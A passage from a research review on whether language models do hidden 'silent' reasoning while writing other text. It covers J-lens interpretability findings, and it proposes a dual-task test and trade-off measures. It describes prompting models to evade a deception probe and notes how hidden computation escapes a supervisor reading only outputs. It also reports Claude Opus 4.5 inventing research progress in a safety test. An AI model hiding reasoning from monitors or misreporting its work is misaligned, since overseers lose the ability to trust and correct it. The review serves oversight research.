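| Two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| A city or element name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| A city or element name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Middle value of the equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The ICML 2026 abstract by Brauer and colleagues gives 80 to 95 percent for the tasks without equations. All these figures come from questions the models answered correctly.

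The judge might have been guessing from context, so the researchers removed everything except numbers from its list. Its success rate with two facts in DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3 to 36.4 percent, about the rate without a judge. It had been using element names and similar clues to pick out the right numbers. A real investigator could legitimately use those clues, but the higher rate doesn't measure how clearly the numbers themselves stood out.

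### Hidden from the text but not from every observer

A supervisor who can inspect the model's internal activity may therefore notice a silent task that someone reading only its output would miss. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, normally only the developer has that access.

The J-lens has revealed considerations that a model left out of its reply. In one safety test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. The model ignored the results and reported invented research progress instead. While the model was reading the results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently recognised them as an attempt to manipulate it.

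The J-lens doesn't show all silent work. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping character counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When someone asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently tracked the length in both cases, but in a form the J-lens could read only when the model needed to report the length or reason with it. The J-lens might miss a well-practised silent task in the same way.

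Both lenses are also limited to single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so the J-lens shows only "black", and a plan or a probability distribution may not correspond to any single word. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose results are easy to name, and the tasks gave the models no incentive to hide them.

A model that tried to hide its internal activity would be a harder test. The 14-model study included a small test of this kind, in which Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B deliberately answered some questions wrongly while a probe looked for signs of deception. Telling the models to suppress those signs didn't make the probe less accurate. But the models were only prompted to do this, and training a model to evade a probe might work better.

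### Whether a private choice stays fixed

Someone who secretly picks a number should give answers consistent with it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a fixed reply confirming that the model had chosen, they asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on. They asked each question in a separate conversation and ran 200 trials per number.

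A model that picks one number and answers honestly will answer yes to exactly one of the ten questions. The ten rates of "yes" should therefore add up to 1, even if the number varies between trials. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was within 0.05 of zero because they almost always answered no, whatever the number. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 never answered yes.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a passing total of 1.085 with numbers from 1 to 10, but this looks like a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 with numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 with numbers from 1 to 20. Its individual answers also suggest that it leaned towards seven but decided only when asked. It said yes to seven in 60.5 percent of trials and to six in 20 percent. A transformer's stored state depends on the text so far, which was the same in every trial until the question, so if the model had already settled on seven,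 it should have said yes to seven nearly every time.

Huang and colleagues also had models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5 percent of games, which the researchers attribute mainly to the lack of a stable private choice. But it still contradicted itself in 79 percent of games when they named the object at every step, so that it had nothing to remember, and in 72.5 percent when they also gave it the correct rankings of objects by properties such as weight and size. Most of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects, so the number game is better evidence.

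The J-lens gives a different impression. In seven examples, a user asked Claude to think of an item from some category without revealing it yet. While Claude was still reading the request, the item it later named was already at or near the top of the J-lens ranking. In the base model, that item typically wasn't near the top.

These results can both be right. A category may have an obvious favourite, such as soccer for sports, that ranks highest both when the model reads the request and when it has to answer. The J-lens would then show the same item both times even if the model had stored nothing. The tests also differ. To name an item, the model only needs the favourite to rank highest, but to answer "Is it seven?" it has to treat the favourite as a choice it has already made. The Claude models are also newer than most of the models in the number game, which date from 2024 or early 2025.

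A model's report about itself can depend on its earlier internal states. Lindsey forced Claude to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. When he added the concept vector for "bread" to the model's states before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said the word was intentional. Adding the vector afterwards, while the model read the question, had no similar effect, so the answer depended on what the model had stored before the reply. But because Lindsey added that state himself, the experiment doesn't show that a model keeps its own secret choice. To show that, a researcher would have to replace the item stored during the request, leave all later positions unchanged, and find that the model then names the replacement.

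## Two silent tasks competing inside the model

A model that can do one silent task while copying a sentence might also manage two. Anthropic's researchers tested this in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for both tasks at each copied token, so their results show whether and where the tasks interfered with each other.

### Fruit, farm animals and a sum

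Claude copied a fixed sentence, as in the painting case, but the prompt told it to concentrate on two other things. These were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and the calculation 3² − 2. The researchers applied the J-lens at the copied tokens and noted which task the words it listed belonged to.

When the two silent tasks were both concepts, citrus words and farm-animal words alternated in the list at "ook", and neither kind appeared at "on". When the tasks were citrus fruits and the sum, the fruit words appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". When the sum was the only silent task, "nine" and "seven" appeared at "ook", so adding the fruit task may have caused the sum to appear at a different token, though these are single examples.

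To measure this over many trials, the researchers calculated co-occupancy. They took the tokens where one task had a word in the J-lens's top ten and measured how often the other task did too. Independent tasks will still overlap sometimes, especially if their words tend to appear at the same tokens. The researchers estimated this background rate with a shuffled control, taking the other task's presence from a separate prompt that gave Claude only one of the tasks.

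| Silent tasks | Co-occupancy | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a sum | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts shared tokens about as often as they would by chance. A concept and the answer to the sum shared tokens only about a third as often as chance would predict.

The researchers also checked whether each task reached the top five anywhere in the copied sentence. Adding a second task usually made little difference, but the share of trials in which the answer to the sum reached the top five fell from 95 to 72 percent. The second task thus disrupted the calculation more than the concept. Doherty and colleagues found the opposite in people, who still judged sums fairly well but forgot their letters, possibly because they had to respond to each sum, whereas nobody asked Claude for its answer.

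### Taking turns or fading

The researchers conclude that a calculation keeps other content out of the tokens it occupies. On this view, Claude keeps copying while it switches between the two silent tasks from token to token.

The shuffled control doesn't fully establish this, because it uses how often each task appears when Claude does it alone. If the answer appears less often under a double load, it will also overlap with the concept less often, even if neither task avoids the other. Suppose the sentence has ten tokens and the answer is equally likely to appear at each one. A fall from 95 to 72 percent for the whole sentence would then mean a fall from about 26 to 12 percent at each token, and the expected overlap would drop from 0.29 to about 0.13. The measured overlap of 0.09 is only slightly lower than that. This calculation is rough, and the two measures use different cutoffs, but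 it suggests that the answer appearing less often could explain a good part of the result.

A top-ten list also has limited space, so words from one task can crowd out words from the other. Crowding alone is an unlikely explanation, because two concepts also bring many competing words, yet they readily appear at the same token. But a calculation might produce a stronger signal than a concept, in which case the fruit could remain in the model's internal state without reaching the top ten.

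Even if Claude does switch, it may not have to pause one task and resume it later, as Borst's students did. The sum is so short that Claude could start it again each time it returned to that task. A calculation too long for one pass would be a much harder test of switching.

The experiment also never paired two calculations. Concentrating on citrus fruits involves no steps, so Claude had at most one very short line of silent reasoning. Nobody appears to have had a model work silently on two multi-step problems at once and examined both computations inside it.

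The researchers scored only whether a word appeared in a readout, so the 72 percent doesn't measure accuracy either. Claude might have answered correctly on some of the other 28 percent of trials, because it held the answer in another form or could work it out when asked. It might also have answered wrongly on some trials where "seven" did appear.

### How much the J-space holds

Two lines of reasoning need room for at least two intermediate results. To estimate how much the J-space holds, the researchers rebuilt internal states from J-lens vectors, each of which stands for one word. They kept adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. Almost no vectors passed this test in the first third of the layers, but about 25 typically did in the middle layers. Together these vectors accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's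 internal state, beyond what random directions would explain.

Counting all 25 words overstates the number of separate thoughts, because several words can relate to one concept. After Claude had read only "shark", the J-lens also listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". To count unrelated concepts, the researchers gave Claude lists of 80 random words and checked which ones ranked in the J-lens's top 25 at each comma. Only about six of the words read so far were present, and this number didn't grow as the list continued. That total covers many layers, and only one or two words were present at any single layer.

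By contrast, when a list came from one category, almost all 80 words appeared in the J-lens within the first few items, including words Claude hadn't read yet, so the J-lens was picking up the category rather than a memory of each item. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals. Within a category, words stayed long after Claude had read them, so a change of topic clears the J-space more than reading more tokens does.

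A limit of one or two unrelated concepts per layer would leave little room for two lines of reasoning. Using different layers could help, but only to a point, because each step has to come after the one it depends on. However, nobody told Claude to remember the lists, so an instruction to do so might raise the number above six. If a word drops out, attention can still retrieve it from an earlier token.

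The model may be limited by reading out information rather than by storing it. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested three families of models on the N-back task, in which the model has to identify whether the current letter matches the one *N* places earlier. Models did worse as *N* grew, and their false alarms came mostly when the match was at a neighbouring position. Yet on most of the matches they missed, the relevant attention heads had attended to the right letter. Gong could also determine the position of the match almost perfectly from the model's internal state, even when the model gave a false alarm.

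Sharpening the models' attention barely helped, but suppressing the identity of the other letters improved performance in nearly every condition. The models had found the right letter, but the other letters then interfered with the decision. Two problems solved silently could interfere in the same way. A model might hold both intermediate results and still use the wrong one for the next step.

### Choosing one reading of an ambiguous word

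The J-space also seems to settle quickly on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. The researchers took 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a weighted mixture of the embeddings of two country names. They used 16 pairs of countries and varied the weights from entirely one country to entirely the other.

In the early layers, the internal state roughly followed the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the state was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the weights changed. At the most ambiguous weights, the model chose one country in some sentences and the other in the rest, with few cases in between. The J-space part of the state split more sharply than the rest of it.

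This resembles what Wu and colleagues found when they fed mixtures of tokens to larger open models. But the two countries were competing meanings of a single word, so there was good reason for the model to pick one. Fruit and farm animals don't compete this way, and they shared tokens freely. Early commitment therefore makes it harder for a model to keep two answers to one question than two separate subjects.

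### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the J-space to find out which abilities depend on it. At each token, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying its answer.

Removing these vectors over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Claude did about as well as before at judging sentiment, finding the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. Copying is probably a routine task like these, but two silent problems would both depend on the part of the internal state that the researchers removed.

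The removal hurt Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Writing down an intermediate result evidently reduces the need to hold it internally. If so, a silent problem might be easier to combine with written reasoning than with another silent problem, but no experiment has compared the two.

Removing Claude's J-space impaired more than the higher-order functions that Anthropic's summary says were lost. The summary says that Claude "still interacted normally", but Claude also did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at recalling trivia, translating, summarising and writing sonnets. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, adds that stronger removal, or removal in later layers, can make the text less coherent. The removal is therefore only partly selective, and routine work is not cleanly separated from reasoning.

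*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested in three other models whether the damage depends on what is removed. Deleting the vector for the concept a question was about changed 28 to 39 percent of answers, while deleting an unrelated word's vector changed none. Two of the models were looped, meaning they run through the same layers more than once, and a later pass could restore a single deleted vector. Deleting one vector at a time therefore underestimates how much a looped model relies on it.

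Silent tasks may also compete for the attention heads that carry information between tokens. Some of Claude's heads specialise in moving J-space content this way. The researchers switched off the 1 percent of heads that did this best. At the worst-affected layers, 67 percent of the words in the J-lens's top 25 remained, compared with 86 percent when they switched off the same number of random heads. Claude's most likely next word changed at only 5 percent of tokens.

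However, the rate at which Claude could report a concept that the researchers had planted in an earlier message fell from 54 to 9 percent. A silent task that persists across a sentence probably depends on the same heads. Two such tasks would then have to share them, though nobody has tested whether sharing causes interference.

### The comparison with a human workspace

The J-space experiments draw on global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. In this theory, many specialised brain processes work in parallel, and a small shared workspace makes a few selected contents available to all of them. This section concerns the theory's claim that the workspace handles one thing at a time, not whether Claude is conscious.

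The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory, and Anthropic invited them to comment on the paper. They think the limited workspace explains the psychological refractory period, the delay in responding to the second of two signals. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they proposed testing Claude for a comparable limit by asking it to hold two concepts at once. If the J-space has such a limit, the concepts should interfere with each other.

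Anthropic's researchers ran further experiments while the commentary was in progress, and Dehaene and Naccache added a note on the results. They wrote that combining a concept with an arithmetic task moderately reduced the model's "performance", and took this as a sign of limited capacity. But the researchers had measured how often the answer appeared in the J-lens, not how often Claude answered correctly. Dehaene and Naccache also left out the result of the test they had proposed, in which two concepts hardly interfered with each other.

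That result doesn't count strongly against the comparison with people, because their refractory period arises when they choose responses or retrieve facts, not when they merely keep something in mind. If holding a second concept takes up little of Claude's capacity and calculating takes up more, its limit looks somewhat like the one Pashler described. If the fruit really did delay the sum from "ook" to "on", that delay would resemble a refractory period, measured in tokens instead of milliseconds. But no one has reported whether a second silent task consistently delays the answer.

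Dehaene and Naccache were at first struck by the estimate of 25 active concepts, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. They suspected that many of the 25 were different words for the same idea, and the list experiments later supported this. They still say it is unclear whether the model's limits are similar to those of people.

A transformer can also look back at any earlier token, so it has less need than a person to keep everything in its workspace. A preliminary test suggests that the J-space still helps when related words are far apart. The researchers gave Claude sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence beginning with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when many other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.

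### Objections to the workspace reading

Anthropic published three commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some of Claude's internal states are unusually available for reporting and reasoning. They are less sure that these states form a single stream with shared machinery. Arithmetic and creative writing, for instance, might each have their own accessible states and hardly affect each other.

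Two silent tasks would have little reason to compete if they shared no machinery. The low overlap between a concept and a sum is therefore some evidence for a shared stream, though fading explains part of the low overlap, which weakens the evidence.

Butlin and colleagues also point out that the J-lens may undercount what the model holds, because it is limited to single tokens. This weakens the capacity estimates more than the co-occupancy result, because the researchers looked for the same words with one silent task and with two. The comparison is still fair if the J-lens misses half of the relevant content in both conditions, but not if adding a second task leads the model to store the answer in a form the J-lens can't read.

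Two silent tasks could realistically compete inside a model, because content outside the J-space can determine what the model does. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* split a model's internal state into a J-space part and the rest.

In the 2026 paper, the model accepted 46.7 percent of the test items before any change. Swapping only the J-space part left this figure between 45 and 46.7 percent, but swapping the rest reduced it to zero. A silent task that works this way could run without leaving a trace in the J-lens.

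The lens may also be poor at showing results that the model won't use for some time. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the lens's signal comes from effects on the nearest outputs and from a few positions. An answer that the model has computed but won't write until the end of a long text might therefore show up only weakly.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the remaining commentary. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he isn't convinced by all the details about its structure, including the capacity estimates. His team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They had moderate success when they told the model to think about something while copying, but couldn't reproduce the arithmetic results. Nanda says this could be due to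 mistakes by his team or to the model's weaker abilities. Until someone reproduces those results in another model, it is hard to know whether the competition between a concept and a sum occurs outside Claude.

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, makes a more basic objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. The J-lens is built to find states that affect what the model may say, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. Hoel thinks it also follows naturally that the model uses them in reasoning. He notes that the older logit lens finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers chose where the workspace ends partly after seeing the data. Someone else's early analysis of open models didn't show the sharp division into three groups of layers that appears in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

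The count of six unrelated words depends on how many layers the researchers include, so the uncertain boundary affects it. The boundary is a weaker objection to the claim about reasoning. In 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the researchers replaced the model's representation of that step with a different one. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer to match the new step in 61 percent of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent. When they also kept the remainder from influencing the J-space, the remainder's figure fell to 6 percent. The J-lens's design doesn't guarantee this result, because the remainder could have carried the reasoning.

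The J-lens also doesn't show how the words it lists fit together. It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which belongs with which. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space helps a model keep track of such pairings. Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors from Gemma 3 27B reduced its ability to match items with their roles by 0.28 to 0.33, depending on the version of the lens, which exceeded the threshold of 0.05 set in advance. Removing random directions did less damage. The J-space therefore seems to contribute to these pairings even though the J-lens doesn't show them. If a model were silently working out two sums and the J-lens listed "nine" and "twelve", a researcher couldn't tell which number belonged to which sum, or whether the model had mixed them up.

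## How the capacity could be measured

No published experiment appears to have given a language model two multi-step problems, had it work on both without writing out its reasoning, and then checked the two answers separately. Such a test is feasible with current open-weight models. Most parts of the design proposed here come from published work, much of it by psychologists who study whether people can recognise two words at once.

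### Two problems and a late question

White, Palmer and Boynton (2019), in *Visual word recognition*, flashed two words on a screen, one above the other, and then covered both with a pattern. On some trials, a mark showed people beforehand which word to judge. On the others, they had to judge both. Both words appeared on every trial, and the right answer for one gave no clue to the other, so any drop in accuracy when people judged both came from dividing attention. The researchers adjusted the delay before the pattern for each person until accuracy on a single word was about 80 percent.

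A test for a language model can follow the same plan. Every prompt contains two problems, A and B. In the single condition, the prompt starts by identifying the problem the model will have to answer. In the paired condition, it starts with a notice that either may come up. Every prompt ends with a request for one of the two answers, and the model replies with a single number, so it doesn't have to add its two results, which GPT-3.5 had to do in *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* by meemi and Järviniemi.

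When the question comes after the problems, a transformer can attend back to them and solve only the one it is asked about. It would then do equally well in both conditions without having worked on two problems. People in White and colleagues' experiment couldn't do this because the pattern had wiped out the words. The tester can get the same effect in a model by blocking attention from the question back to the problems, so that the model has to rely on what it stored in between. The single condition needs the same block, because the block alone may lower accuracy.

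A model that reads A before B could also finish A first. To prevent this, both problems can depend on a starting value given at the end of the prompt. The prompt might list two shuffling functions, *f* and *g*, and then state that *x* = 7. Problem A is *f*(*f*(*f*(*x*))) and problem B is *g*(*g*(*g*(*x*))). The model can't start either chain until it reaches the 7, unless it works out the result for every possible *x*. Neither chain uses the other's results, and if the tester draws the functions at random, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other.

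If the question immediately follows the 7, both chains have to run in one forward pass. With 100 tokens of other text in between, the model could work on A at some tokens and on B at others. The low co-occupancy of a concept and a sum in Claude may reflect such switching. In earlier work by White and colleagues, people judged the colour of two words without loss, but they may have had time to check one word and then the other. When the researchers cut the delay to about 31 milliseconds, the judgements still looked parallel. A tester can likewise start with no text between the 7 and the question, then add some.

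People have to give their two answers one after the other, which can make the second answer worse. With a model, a tester can copy the key-value cache and ask for A in one copy and B in the other, so both answers start from the same internal state. Baherwani and colleagues suggest a related test: drawing repeated answers from the same stored filler states to see whether those states hold several candidates.

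### Cost, step ratio and joint accuracy

The dual-task cost for each problem is the model's accuracy in the single condition minus its accuracy in the paired condition. It depends heavily on how hard the problems are. *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift*, the 2026 study in which models wrote a phrase up to 240 times, also measured how many arithmetic operations each model could handle silently with no main task. Claude Opus 4.5 got half the problems right at about 5.2 operations, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 at about 3.8, and GPT-4.1 at 3.1. A four-step problem would therefore be fairly easy for Opus 4.5 and too hard for GPT-4.1, so the tester has to set the difficulty separately for each model.

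These half-way points also provide a measure that doesn't depend on choosing one difficulty. Let *d* be the number of steps at which the model solves half the problems in the single condition. The tester then lengthens both problems together and finds *d*₁ and *d*₂, the number of steps at which the model gets each one right half the time in the paired condition. The step ratio is

*R* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / *d*

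Suppose a model can manage six steps on a single problem. If it manages three on each problem in a pair, *R* is 1, which suggests that the problems share a fixed number of steps. If it manages six on each, *R* is 2, which suggests full parallelism. The idea comes from the GPT-3.5 study, which found limits of five operations for one pile of rocks and four in total for two piles. Those limits would make *R* roughly 0.8, or 1 if the final addition counts as a step.

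When A and B are different kinds of problem, their steps aren't comparable, so the tester can divide each paired depth by the single depth for that kind of problem and add the two fractions. If the two single depths are equal, this gives the same *R*.

Joint accuracy is the share of runs in which the model gets both answers right. At a fixed difficulty, the tester can compare it with the product of the model's accuracies on each problem alone, which is the joint accuracy expected if the problems don't affect each other. Joint accuracy can fall short because the model is less accurate on each problem when they are paired, or because getting one right makes it more likely to get the other wrong. Comparing joint accuracy with the product of the two accuracies measured in the pair isolates the second effect.

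### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model working on one problem gets every two-step problem right and 96 percent of three-step problems. From four to eight steps, its accuracy falls to 88, 72, 50, 28 and 12 percent. Its *d* is therefore 6. It might handle a pair of problems in any of these ways:

- With a shared budget, each chain gets half the steps. A three-step problem in a pair is then as hard as a six-step problem alone.
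- With switching, the model picks one problem at random on each run, solves it as well as it would alone, and gets nowhere with the other.
- With full parallelism, it solves each problem as well as it would alone.

Ignoring lucky guesses, the results would be:

| Measure | Shared budget | Switching | Full parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each problem, two steps | 88% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on each problem, three steps | 50% | 48% | 96% |
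| Accuracy on each problem, four steps | 12% | 44% | 88% |
| Cost at three steps | 46 points | 48 points | 0 points |
| Both answers right at three steps | 25% | 0% | 92% |
| Product of paired accuracies at three steps | 25% | 23% | 92% |
| Step ratio *R* | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |

When each problem takes three steps, the drop in accuracy from adding a second problem clearly identifies full parallelism, but it can't distinguish a shared budget from switching, where the model works on only one problem per run. Joint accuracy can distinguish them, because a model that switches never gets both problems right in the same run.

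*R* is misleading if the model switches. The value of 0.67 comes from the shape of this model's accuracy curve and is little evidence of how it divides its work. If the model's accuracy were 100 percent up to five steps and 50 percent at six, it would score 50 percent on each of two five-step problems by switching. *R* would then be 10/6, or about 1.7, which suggests nearly parallel reasoning even though the model never works on both problems in the same run. A tester should therefore report *R* only alongside joint accuracy.

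Joint accuracy can also mislead, because the 25 percent expected from a shared budget assumes that success on one problem is unrelated to success on the other. If some prompts are easier to process than others, the model will tend to get both answers right or both wrong, and joint accuracy could be as high as 50 percent. White and colleagues found this pattern when people judged the colours of two words: they were more likely to be right about one word if they were right about the other. This correlation could partly hide switching. Pairing each problem with several others would help the tester estimate how much of the correlation comes from the prompts.

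Number answers make switching much easier to detect than yes-or-no answers do. Suppose that on each trial people judge one word with 80 percent accuracy and guess the other with 50 percent accuracy. If they switch evenly between the words, they get each one right on 65 percent of trials. The product of those two rates is about 42 percent, while they get both words right on 40 percent of trials. That two-point difference is easy to miss, whereas the difference in the example with number answers is 23 points.

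Campbell, Oppenheimer and White (2024) ran into this problem in *Severe processing capacity limits for sub-lexical features of letter strings*. Eleven people judged whether each of two letter strings contained a vowel. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their loss of accuracy when they judged both strings was within about 0.005 of what switching predicts and 0.08 from what a shared capacity predicts. Accuracy on one string was only 0.04 lower when the person got the other one right. Switching predicts a larger drop, and the researchers relied mainly on the overall loss.

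### The trade-off curve

A score on only one of two paired tasks can't show how a model divides its effort between them. Campbell and colleagues estimated that people judging two strings processed the top one on 74 percent of trials, although nobody had told them to favour it. A tester who scored only the top string would have underestimated how much judging two strings at once hurt performance.

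Psychologists plot performance on one of two tasks against performance on the other, for every way a person might divide their effort between them. Norman and Bobrow introduced this plot in 1975 and called it the performance operating characteristic. Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, compare it to the choice of a farmer who must divide a fixed amount of land, labour and fertiliser between corn and rice. Each division gives a different pair of harvests, and the curve joins the best pairs the farmer can achieve. Its slope shows how much rice the farmer gives up for a little more corn.

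To trace the curve, the tester has to vary how effort is divided between the two tasks. In *The Dynamics of Capacity Allocation in Single and Dual Task Performance*, Bartell had people tap back and forth while naming digits, and told them to divide their effort 75 to 25, 50 to 50 or 25 to 75. A language model may not be able to follow such an instruction. The tester could instead say that A will come up in 75 percent of prompts, and have it come up in 75 percent of the solved examples in the prompt.

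If the model solves the two problems fully in parallel, the curve is a square corner, because the model can reach its best score on both at once. If it switches between them from run to run, the curve is a straight line between the scores it gets on each problem alone. In the example with three-step problems, a model that works on A in 75 percent of runs and on B in the rest would get 72 percent on A and 24 percent on B.

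The curve for a shared budget depends on difficulty. With two-step problems, an even split gives 88 percent on each, compared with 50 percent from switching. With four-step problems, an even split gives 12 percent on each, while switching gives 44. On these harder pairs, a model that can control its budget would do better to drop one problem, which would make it look as if it could only switch. Easy pairs are therefore a better test of whether a model can share its capacity, as long as they aren't so easy that it has capacity to spare.

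Spare capacity can make two tasks look independent when they aren't. Norman and Bobrow called performance "data-limited" when extra resources no longer improve it. For example, a model that doesn't know a fact can't answer a question about it however much computation it uses, and a model that copies perfectly with little computation can't copy any better. *Course Handout*, a teaching text on their theory, quotes them as saying that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions". Taking some capacity away from either task may therefore not lower its performance, so the curve will have a flat stretch even if the tasks draw on the same resources.

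Navon and Gopher also argue that people have several mechanisms, each with its own capacity, and that two tasks conflict to the extent that they need the same mechanisms. If language models are similar, a model's value of *R* depends on which two tasks it is given.

### From copying to reasoning

The same method can test whether a model can work silently on one problem while writing something else. The model's main task is to write the text between the starting value and the question, and its silent task is problem A.

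The tester must be able to make the main task harder in small steps, and the task must have only one correct output, so that the model can't record results from the silent task in its choice of words. Repeated lookups meet both requirements. At the easiest level, the model copies a list of numbers. At the second, it starts from a number, applies *g* repeatedly and writes down every result. At the third, it writes only every second result, which takes two dependent lookups per number written, and at the fourth, only every third. The tester inserts *x* = 7 after the tenth number and asks for *f*(*f*(*f*(*x*))) after the thirtieth, so the silent task can't begin before the main one.

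The tester can also measure how much the main task suffers by counting the wrong numbers in the list, which wasn't possible in the study with the repeated phrase. Plotting the depth of the silent task against the number of lookups per written number gives a trade-off curve in steps. If the silent task loses no steps during copying but loses one for every lookup added to the main task, the two tasks share a limited capacity that copying barely uses.

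At the last level, the model writes a solution to an ordinary word problem, which is closer to what a supervisor would read. Because the model chooses its words, it could hide results in the wording. To check for this, the tester should also supply the same solution as ready-made text.

### Ruling out other explanations

Dissimilar problems may interfere with each other less inside the model than similar ones, as the GPT-3.5 researchers suggested, but combining different kinds of problem can also lower performance. Lee and Strother (2025), in *Lateralized costs of divided attention to faces*, point out that part of the loss in an earlier study may have come from having people make different judgements about two faces, so they used the same judgement for both. For a language model, the tester should pair lookups with lookups, arithmetic with arithmetic, and lookups with arithmetic, and compare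 each pair with the same problems given one at a time.

When the two problems are similar, the tester should also count swaps, in which the model gives the answer to B when asked for A. A swap counts as an error, but it shows that the model had worked out the other answer and lost track of which problem it belonged to. Campbell and colleagues calculated that people would have to confuse the two positions on about 10 percent of paired trials to explain one of their results.

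Each problem should be new, with randomly drawn functions, so that the model can't have memorised the answer. The same set of problems should appear in every condition, as in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues. The set also has to be large, because at 50 percent accuracy the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 problems and about 1.6 with 1,000.

Adding text can raise accuracy even when the text positions can't attend to the question, as the masking result in Qwen3-235B showed. The tester should run a version in which the final question can attend to *f*, *g* and *x* but the text positions can't. If the text still raises accuracy, the gain can't come from silent work on the problem at those positions. A second version should also stop the final question from attending to *f*, *g* and *x*. Accuracy should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the model has some other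 way to access the problem.

Accuracy figures have to include replies that were rejected because the model didn't write the filler as asked. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write its own filler before solving equations, and it did so in 71 percent of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy was 39.2 percent with dots and 45.8 percent with counting, compared with 28.7 percent without filler. If the same share of replies failed for both kinds of filler and all of them counted as wrong, the scores with filler would fall to about 28 and 33 percent, close to the score without it. That is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems. Reporting accuracy with and without the rejected replies would show how much the result depends on them.

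### Changing one problem without the other

A model could score well on both problems without keeping them separate internally. To check whether it keeps them separate, the tester can change an intermediate result of one problem and see which answers change.

Suppose *f* takes 7 to 12, 12 to 3, and 3 to 20, while *g* takes 7 to 5, 5 to 18, and 18 to 9. The correct answers are then 20 for problem A and 9 for problem B. After the model looks up 12 but before it uses that result, the tester replaces the internal state for 12 with the state for 15. If *f* takes 15 to 8 and 8 to 26, the answer to A should become 26, while the answer to B should still be 9. The tester then replaces the state for 5 in problem B and checks that the answer to B changes as predicted while the answer to A stays at 20. If both tests succeed over many problems, neither chain uses the other's intermediate results.

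In the closest published experiment, Brauer and colleagues separately changed two recalled facts by transplanting the entries stored at different dots. But the model added the two facts together, so any successful change to either one altered its only answer. The model would have to give two separate answers for researchers to see whether one stays the same when the other is changed.

A transplant can simply damage the calculation, as it often did in Brauer and colleagues' equations, so whether B gives the predicted answer matters more than whether its answer changes. The tester should make a random change of the same size for comparison. If B fails equally often after the random change, its errors after the transplant are probably due to damage. If the transplant makes B give the answer that *g* would produce from 15, the model has used a value from one problem in the other.

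When the answer to A doesn't change, the model may not use the altered state, or it may keep a second copy of the value elsewhere. The tester can therefore learn about independence only from trials in which the intended answer changes.

The intervention test also doesn't measure capacity. A model whose two chains share a limited number of steps could pass it, because the chains can compete for steps without using each other's results. A model could also pass by switching between chains that run at different tokens. To show two independent lines of reasoning in the same forward pass, a model would therefore have to pass the intervention test in both directions and get both answers right about as often as its accuracies on the separate questions predict. The prompt would also need to have no text between the starting value and the question.
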